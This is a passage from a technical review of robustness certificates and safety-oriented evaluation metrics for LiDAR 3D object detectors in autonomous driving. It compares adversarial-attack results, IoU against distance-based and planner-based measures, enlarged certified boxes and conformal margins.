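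The results are similarly mixed when distance varies. Over the full range from 10 to 15 m, CLOCs has certified detection in 61.29% of scenes and a certified IoU in 48.39%, while the search found no failure in 83.87% and 80.65%, respectively. Once the range extends to 13 m, detection is not certified for FocalsConv in any scene, and the search found a detection failure in every one. SECOND has no certified IoU even over the first metre, although the search found no failure there. Huang and colleagues stopped at 15 m because all the detectors performed much worse by that distance, so the results cover only nearby cars.

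The paper concludes that detectors with two sensors are more robust than those with one, but for IoU the two-sensor CLOCs is ahead of the single-sensor SECOND only for larger turns and in the distance tests. At turns of up to 20°, SECOND has a certificate in every scene and CLOCs in only 69%, even though CLOCs contains SECOND.

### What attacks do to the boxes

COMMIT covers the rigid motion of one simulated car. Attack studies use recorded scans and different perturbations, and measure which errors appear in the boxes of unsmoothed detectors.

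*Hi-ALPS* tests six LiDAR detectors, including SECOND, on KITTI at five levels of severity. It changes a quarter or half of the points on each detected object, without using information from inside the network. Small random shifts at level 1 have little effect. With half the points changed, the mean AP over all classes falls to about 75% of its original value at level 2 and to less than half at level 5, although a person can still recognise the objects.

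The study also measures two error rates: the share of clean boxes without a matching perturbed box, and the share of perturbed boxes without a matching clean box. These correspond closely to the two halves of a specification for whole lists. A match has to meet KITTI's IoU thresholds. Both error rates increase from level 1 to level 3, and faster for pedestrians and cyclists than for cars.

The study can count a box as missing even when the detector still finds the object. Added points can make the detector draw a larger box, which may no longer match the clean one, and the study then counts one missing box and one extra box. Such a box violates a size bound and a minimum IoU, but an existence guarantee that requires only a car in roughly the right place could still hold.

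On unaltered scans, the six detectors miss between 25% and 31% of the true cars in an average scene at an IoU threshold of 0.7. Those cars cannot be certified against their true boxes at that threshold, however small the perturbation.

*Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues, 2026) compares two older detectors, PointPillars and CenterPoint, with the newer PillarNeSt and FocalFormer3D. The table shows how much AP each detector lost on nuScenes, relative to clean scans, under three attacks that use the network's internals. The vulnerable group is pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

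| Detector | Cars, points moved | Vulnerable group, points moved | Cars, points added | Cars, points removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 10.0% | 23.9% | 85.4% | 25.9% |
| CenterPoint | 65.5% | 85.8% | 3.9% | 15.1% |
| PillarNeSt | 20.2% | 38.9% | 32.2% | 24.6% |
| FocalFormer3D | 38.9% | 81.5% | 7.8% | 20.6% |

How a detector stores the points affects its robustness more than how new it is, and newer detectors are not consistently more robust. PointPillars and PillarNeSt group points into vertical columns, which makes them less sensitive to moved points but more sensitive to added ones. The other two use small three-dimensional cells and show the opposite pattern. A certificate for moved points alone would therefore make the column-based detectors look safer than they are.

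A fifth, black-box attack, which works without access to the network's internals, reduced AP by at most 2.6% on nuScenes. Chandorkar and colleagues conclude that the detectors are robust to black-box attacks in general. That conclusion is too broad, because the perturbations in *Hi-ALPS* are also black-box and can cut the mean AP by more than half.

Their measurements can be sorted by the specification that each error would break:

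- **Missing objects.** The attacks mostly make detectors miss objects rather than invent them. This breaks an existence guarantee and, with it, any specification that requires a box for the object.
- **Lower scores.** When points move, FocalFormer3D's scores for cars fall by 59% on average. A drop of that size would take the example car from 0.92 to 0.38, which breaks an existence guarantee at a threshold of 0.8 but not at 0.2.
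- **Wrong headings.** Among the objects that the detectors still find, heading is the most sensitive part of the box. This breaks a heading bound, but a minimum IoU may still hold, especially if the box is nearly square or faces backwards.

The losses in the table don't include the heading errors, because nuScenes ignores heading when it matches boxes. When the attack removes points, FocalFormer3D makes fewer wrong predictions, but the remaining boxes are badly misaligned.

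Attacks that move points succeed about as often on objects within 20 m of the sensor as on those farther away, even though nearby objects have many more points.

These findings are consistent with COMMIT's certificates, which apply to smoothed detectors and a different set of perturbations, but they show how much remains uncovered. If half of a car's 400 points move by 0.5 m each, the ℓ2 norm of the change is about 7 m, while smoothing with σ = 0.25 m and 1,000 copies certifies only about 0.6 m. Dividing the range of possible changes into small intervals, as one can for a single angle, would not help, because 200 points that move independently have 600 coordinates.

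## Does guaranteed overlap rule out the errors that matter on the road?

COMMIT's certificates guarantee an IoU of at least 0.5. For the example car, whose rear face is 18 m ahead, a detector could meet that guarantee and still report the rear face 2 m too far away. If a reported box begins a distance d beyond the real rear face, it misses a slice of the car of thickness d, so its IoU is at most 1 − d/l. A guaranteed IoU of t therefore limits this error only to:

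d ≤ (1 − t) · l

At KITTI's IoU threshold of 0.7, a box can miss up to 1.2 m of a 4 m car's length, as it would if it enclosed only the front 2.8 m. Limiting this error to 0.3 m would require an IoU of 0.925. For a 12 m bus, an IoU of 0.7 permits an error of 3.6 m.

### Too near and too far

IoU also gives opposite errors the same score. If the car's box moves 0.3 m towards or away from the sensor, the footprint's IoU is 3.7/4.3 = 0.86. A box that is too near makes the planner brake slightly early, but one that is too far makes it treat the nearest 30 cm of the car as free road.

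In *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World*, Tanaka, Minoda and colleagues (2025) measured how such errors affect driving. They added errors to the true boxes, gave these boxes to a planner driving in simulation, and measured its driving score, where higher is better.

| Error added | AP | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0.928 |
| Objects within 20 m placed 0.6 m too near | 83.2 | 0.935 |
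| Objects within 20 m placed 0.6 m too far | 83.3 | 0.858 |
| Objects beyond 20 m placed 0.6 m too near | 77.3 | 0.931 |
| Objects beyond 20 m placed 0.6 m too far | 77.3 | 0.925 |
| Headings off by 7.5° | 100 | 0.854 |
| Headings off by 30° | 100 | 0.718 |

AP here compares box centres rather than overlaps, but IoU also fails to distinguish near from far. A heading error of 7.5° lowers the driving score about as much as placing nearby objects 0.6 m too far away, yet with that heading error the example car's box would still have an IoU of 0.85. Even a box that faces backwards has an IoU of 1 if it is otherwise correct.

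IoU still has advantages as a certified quantity. It is a single number without units, so one threshold can apply to objects of different sizes. Benchmarks already use it, so certified detection rates are directly comparable with ordinary ones. It also limits errors in position and size together. It doesn't depend on the self-driving car's speed, route or planner, so a certificate stays valid when an engineer replaces the planner. The measures below give up some of this independence to describe driving risk better.

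### Distance to the nearest side

Deng, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting 3D Object Detection From an Egocentric Perspective*, propose the support distance error (SDE). They draw one line through the self-driving car along its direction of travel and another at right angles to it. The support distance SD is the shortest distance from an object's outline to one of these lines. For the example car, it is 1.1 m sideways and 18.0 m forwards. The errors are:

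SDE_lat = SD_lat(true) − SD_lat(reported), and likewise for SDE_lon

SDE = max(|SDE_lat|, |SDE_lon|)

A negative error means the detector places the object's near side too far away. The combined SDE takes absolute values, so it doesn't distinguish negative errors from positive ones. A safety specification should keep the sign and set a stricter limit on negative errors.

Deng and colleagues compared IoU and SDE on cases where the true shapes, a detector's boxes, or both indicated a collision with an enlarged outline of the self-driving car. The mean IoU was 0.903 when both indicated a collision and 0.904 when only one did, so IoU did not separate correct collision predictions from wrong ones. The mean SDE was 11 cm when they agreed and 16 cm when they disagreed.

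Bounds on SDE follow easily from parameter intervals. For a car entirely ahead of the sensor, the forward distance to the nearest corner is:

D = x − (l/2)|cos θ| − (w/2)|sin θ|

D increases with x and decreases with l and w, so the prover uses the ends of those intervals. For the heading, it checks the ends of the interval and any angle inside it where the last two terms peak or have a kink. Take the earlier tolerances of 0.3 m on the example car's centre and 0.2 m on its length, keep the width exact, and let the heading also vary by up to 5°:

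- The nearest possible distance is 19.7 − 2.1 cos 5° − 0.9 sin 5° = 17.53 m.
- The farthest is 20.3 − 1.9 = 18.40 m, at a heading of zero.

SDE_lon therefore lies between −0.40 and +0.47 m. Both limits are exact for these intervals, but they are relative to the true box, which is itself an approximation. When Deng and colleagues measured SDE against LiDAR points collected over time, even the annotated boxes had a mean error of 6 cm within 5 m and 13 cm at 20 to 40 m.

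Tanaka and colleagues use a one-sided rule of this kind. Their planning-aware AP rejects a box if its nearest surface is more than 0.5 m too far away. For nearby objects, shifting the boxes 0.6 m farther away lowers this AP to 24.7, while shifting them 0.6 m closer lowers it only to 76.6.

Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2025), in *Contour Errors*, measure how far each box's corners nearest to the self-driving car lie from the other box's surface. The contour error is the largest of these distances, and a prover could bound it from intervals for the corners. Of the pairs matched by this measure, 47% of cars and 75% of pedestrians had an acceptable contour error but an IoU below 0.7. These figures don't show that IoU rejects safe boxes, because the contour threshold for cars was 2.5 m and the measure treats near and far errors alike.

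### Covering the sides that face the car

Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, start from a requirement instead of an average error. Seen from the self-driving car, the reported box must be no farther away than the true box and must cover all of it. They argue that full 3D containment is unnecessary because only the sides facing the car matter for avoiding a collision. They acknowledge that a detector could meet the requirement by placing every box directly in front of the car, so an accuracy measure is still needed.

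Their measure, USC (Uncompromising Spatial Constraints), checks coverage in the image and distance on the ground. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, give its graded form as a product:

USC = (share of the true box's image area that the reported box covers) × (distance ratio)

The distance ratio is the geometric mean of three values, one each for the nearest corner and the two outermost visible corners. Each value is the true distance divided by the reported distance, capped at 1. The published formula has a maximum where this cap requires a minimum, so as printed it would never penalise a box for being too far away.

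EC-IoU, short for ego-centric IoU, instead gives more weight to the near parts of the object. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *EC-IoU*, give each point of the true footprint G the weight

ω = (distance to the centre of G / distance to the point)^α

Writing W for weighted area and P for the reported footprint, they define:

EC-IoU = W(P ∩ G) / (W(G) + |P| − |P ∩ G|)

The next table compares the measures for the example car, with α = 2 and a sensor 1.8 m above the road.

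| Measure | Box 0.3 m too near | Box 0.3 m too far |
|---|---|---|
| IoU of the footprints | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| SDE_lon | +0.3 m | −0.3 m |
| USC | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| EC-IoU | 0.87 | 0.85 |

EC-IoU gives the two boxes nearly the same score at this distance, because its weights depend on relative distances and approach 1 as an object gets farther away. A threshold of 0.7 would accept both boxes.

The strict version of USC has the opposite problem, since it rejects even the nearer box. The car is slightly to the left, so the sensor sees its right side as well as its rear. A box that is 0.3 m too near leaves the far end of that side uncovered. If a detector reports boxes of exactly the right size, almost any perturbation will break strict coverage.

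Both measures can be bounded from parameter intervals. For USC, the prover would bound each corner's distance and its position in the image, allowing for changes in which corners are visible. For EC-IoU, let ω_max be the largest weight in G. Then:

EC-IoU ≥ (W(G) − ω_max · |G outside P|) / (W(G) + |P outside G|)

The methods for bounding IoU also bound the two unshared areas. For a shift of 0.3 m, this formula gives 0.845, just below the true minimum of 0.847.

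Some evidence links these measures to driving safety. In the 2026 paper, Liao and colleagues report the strength of the correlation between detectors' scores and their collision rates in simulation as 0.70 for AP, 0.81 for nuScenes' overall detection score, 0.81 for USC and 0.93 for the average of the last two. USC alone therefore tracks collision rates no better than the nuScenes score does, but it adds useful information. They also added EC-IoU to the training of SparseDrive, a network that detects objects and plans a path. Over ten training runs, the mean collision rate fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, while the detection score dropped by about one point.

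### Changes in the plan

A more direct approach is to ask whether a detection error changes what the self-driving car does. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, trained a planning network that takes a map and the boxes from the last two seconds. For each of several moments in the next four seconds, it outputs a probability distribution over the car's possible positions. Their measure, PKL, compares the distribution p based on the true boxes with the distribution q based on the detector's boxes:

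PKL = Σ over future moments of D(p‖q), where D(p‖q) = Σ p · log(p/q)

PKL is zero if the detector makes no mistakes. Removing nearby or fast vehicles raises PKL more than removing distant or slow ones, whereas the nuScenes score stays roughly the same. The researchers also showed people 75 scenes in which the two measures rated different sets of errors as more dangerous. Of the 730 responses, 79% matched the PKL rating, although some comments suggested that respondents had misunderstood the task.

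PKL is the hardest of these measures to certify. A prover would have to follow every permitted set of boxes through the planning network, including boxes from earlier frames. The boxes enter the network as filled squares on a grid, so small movements cause jumps, and the measure grows without limit as q approaches zero. The result would also apply to only one planner. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) similarly warns against comparing test scores from different planners.

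Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, avoid the planner by calculating how hard the car would have to brake. For an object at distance R, with closing speed v and reaction time t_r, the required deceleration is:

a = v² / (2(R − v · t_r))

This formula applies to detections of objects that don't exist, and a version with acceleration applies to real objects the detector misses. On two driving datasets, 65% to 93% of errors fell below the thresholds for being critical.

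Unlike PKL, this formula is easy to bound. Because a rises with v and falls as R grows, the endpoints of the intervals for v and R are enough to compute the bounds. However, most box certificates don't include speed. Kaul and colleagues also measure R to the object's centre, which understates the braking needed to stop behind it, so the gap between the bumpers is a safer measure.

Under the formula, a box error with the same IoU changes the calculated braking more at higher closing speeds. Suppose the real gap is 16.0 m, the detector's box implies 16.4 m, and the reaction time is 0.3 s. At a closing speed of 5 m/s, the error lowers the calculated braking from 0.86 to 0.84 m/s². At 15 m/s, the drop is from 9.8 to 9.5 m/s², which is close to a car's braking limit.

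### Reporting a larger box

The detector can also use certified intervals to return an enlarged box that contains every box the intervals allow, instead of one box that may be slightly wrong. The self-driving car may have only the altered scan, but if the clean scan is within the perturbation limit of it, intervals computed around the altered scan also contain the box the detector would output for the clean scan. The enlarged box is then certain to cover that box.

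For the example car, let the centre vary by 0.3 m forwards or back and 0.15 m to either side. The enlarged footprint is 4.0 + 2 × 0.3 = 4.6 m long and 1.8 + 2 × 0.15 = 2.1 m wide. The table shows the drawback of this enlargement when the self-driving car is also 1.8 m wide and is driving straight ahead, on course to pass the other car with 20 cm to spare.

| What the certificate guarantees | Enlarged footprint | Free road lost | Remaining clearance |
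|---|---|---|---|
| Centre within 0.3 and 0.15 m | 4.60 × 2.10 m | 2.5 m² | 5 cm |
| The same, and heading within 5° | 4.74 × 2.44 m | 4.4 m² | None: 12 cm into the path |
| Only an IoU of at least 0.7, heading exact | 7.43 × 3.34 m | 17.6 m² | None: 57 cm into the path |

Even under the tightest guarantee, the space reserved for a car takes up a third more road than the car itself. Adding a heading tolerance of 5° makes the planner stop for or steer around a car it could have passed.

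The last row shows that an IoU guarantee gives a planner little help. An IoU of 0.7 doesn't specify where the error lies, so the enlarged box must allow for a car that extends 1.7 m further in either direction. In *Unaligned but Safe*, Schuster, Seferis and colleagues (2022) prove how much a predicted 2D box must be enlarged to cover the true box when their IoU exceeds a threshold. They also show that a smaller enlargement is enough if the planner already keeps a fixed buffer around objects.

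Benchmarks would penalise this kind of caution. If the car's height is also uncertain by 0.1 m at the top and bottom, the first enlarged box has a 3D IoU of only 11.52/17.39 = 0.66 with the clean box. Even if the clean box matches the ground truth exactly, KITTI would count the car as missed.

### Margins learned from data

The enlarged box is certain to cover the clean box, but not the real car. Conformal prediction addresses this by learning a margin from annotated examples:

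1. Run the detector on annotated scans that played no part in its training.
2. For each detected object, find the smallest margin that makes the reported box cover the true one.
3. Sort these margins and choose one high enough for the required success rate. With 99 objects and a target of 90%, this is the 90th smallest.
4. Add that margin to every box the detector reports in future.

If a new object and the 99 examples are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the new object's required margin is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among them. The chosen margin is therefore large enough with probability at least 90%, without any assumptions about the network. Objects from the same scene may not be exchangeable.

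*Perceive With Confidence* (2024) therefore treats a whole environment as one example. It enlarges a robot's predicted boxes until they cover all the true ones from every sampled position. When used with a safe planner, this margin limits the collision rate in new environments drawn in the same way.

Conformal margins can greatly increase coverage. *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* (2023) reports that a detector's 2D boxes fully covered 10.6% of the signals it found. Adding a fixed margin, with a coverage target of 90%, raised this to 92.1%. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) bounds each of a 2D box's four coordinates separately, allowing each a quarter of the permitted error rate. Dividing the rate the same way for a 3D box would allow each of its seven parameters a seventh.

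The overlap guarantee does not protect against a worst-case perturbation, because an attacker who alters only the new scan breaks the exchangeability it depends on. If the learned margin is 0.2 m and the attack shifts every box by 0.5 m, the margin could be too small for every car. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) confirms that imperceptible changes can drastically reduce coverage.

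One response is to attack the calibration data as well. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, find that calibrating with a suitable attack strength can keep coverage near its target under a range of later attacks. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) instead computes how far perturbations of any given size can lower the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction.

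For boxes, a certificate and a conformal margin can be added together. The certified enlargement covers the clean box, and a margin calibrated on clean scans covers the distance from that box to the real object. A margin of 0.2 m on every side expands the certified footprint from 4.6 by 2.1 m to 5.0 by 2.5 m, which is 74% larger than the car's own area. The real car then lies inside with the chosen probability, whichever perturbation in the set occurs. This guarantee requires calibrating the same smoothed detector that the certificate covers and adding the certificate's failure probability to the conformal error rate.

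Unlike a stability certificate, conformal prediction links the detector's box to the real object. It accounts for every kind of error in the calibration data, works with an unmodified detector and needs only one detector run per scan. But its success rate is an average, so at 90% the failures could be concentrated among distant pedestrians. Separate margins for each class reduce this problem. Margins don't help when the detector misses an object entirely, and the railway figures count only the signals that the detector found.
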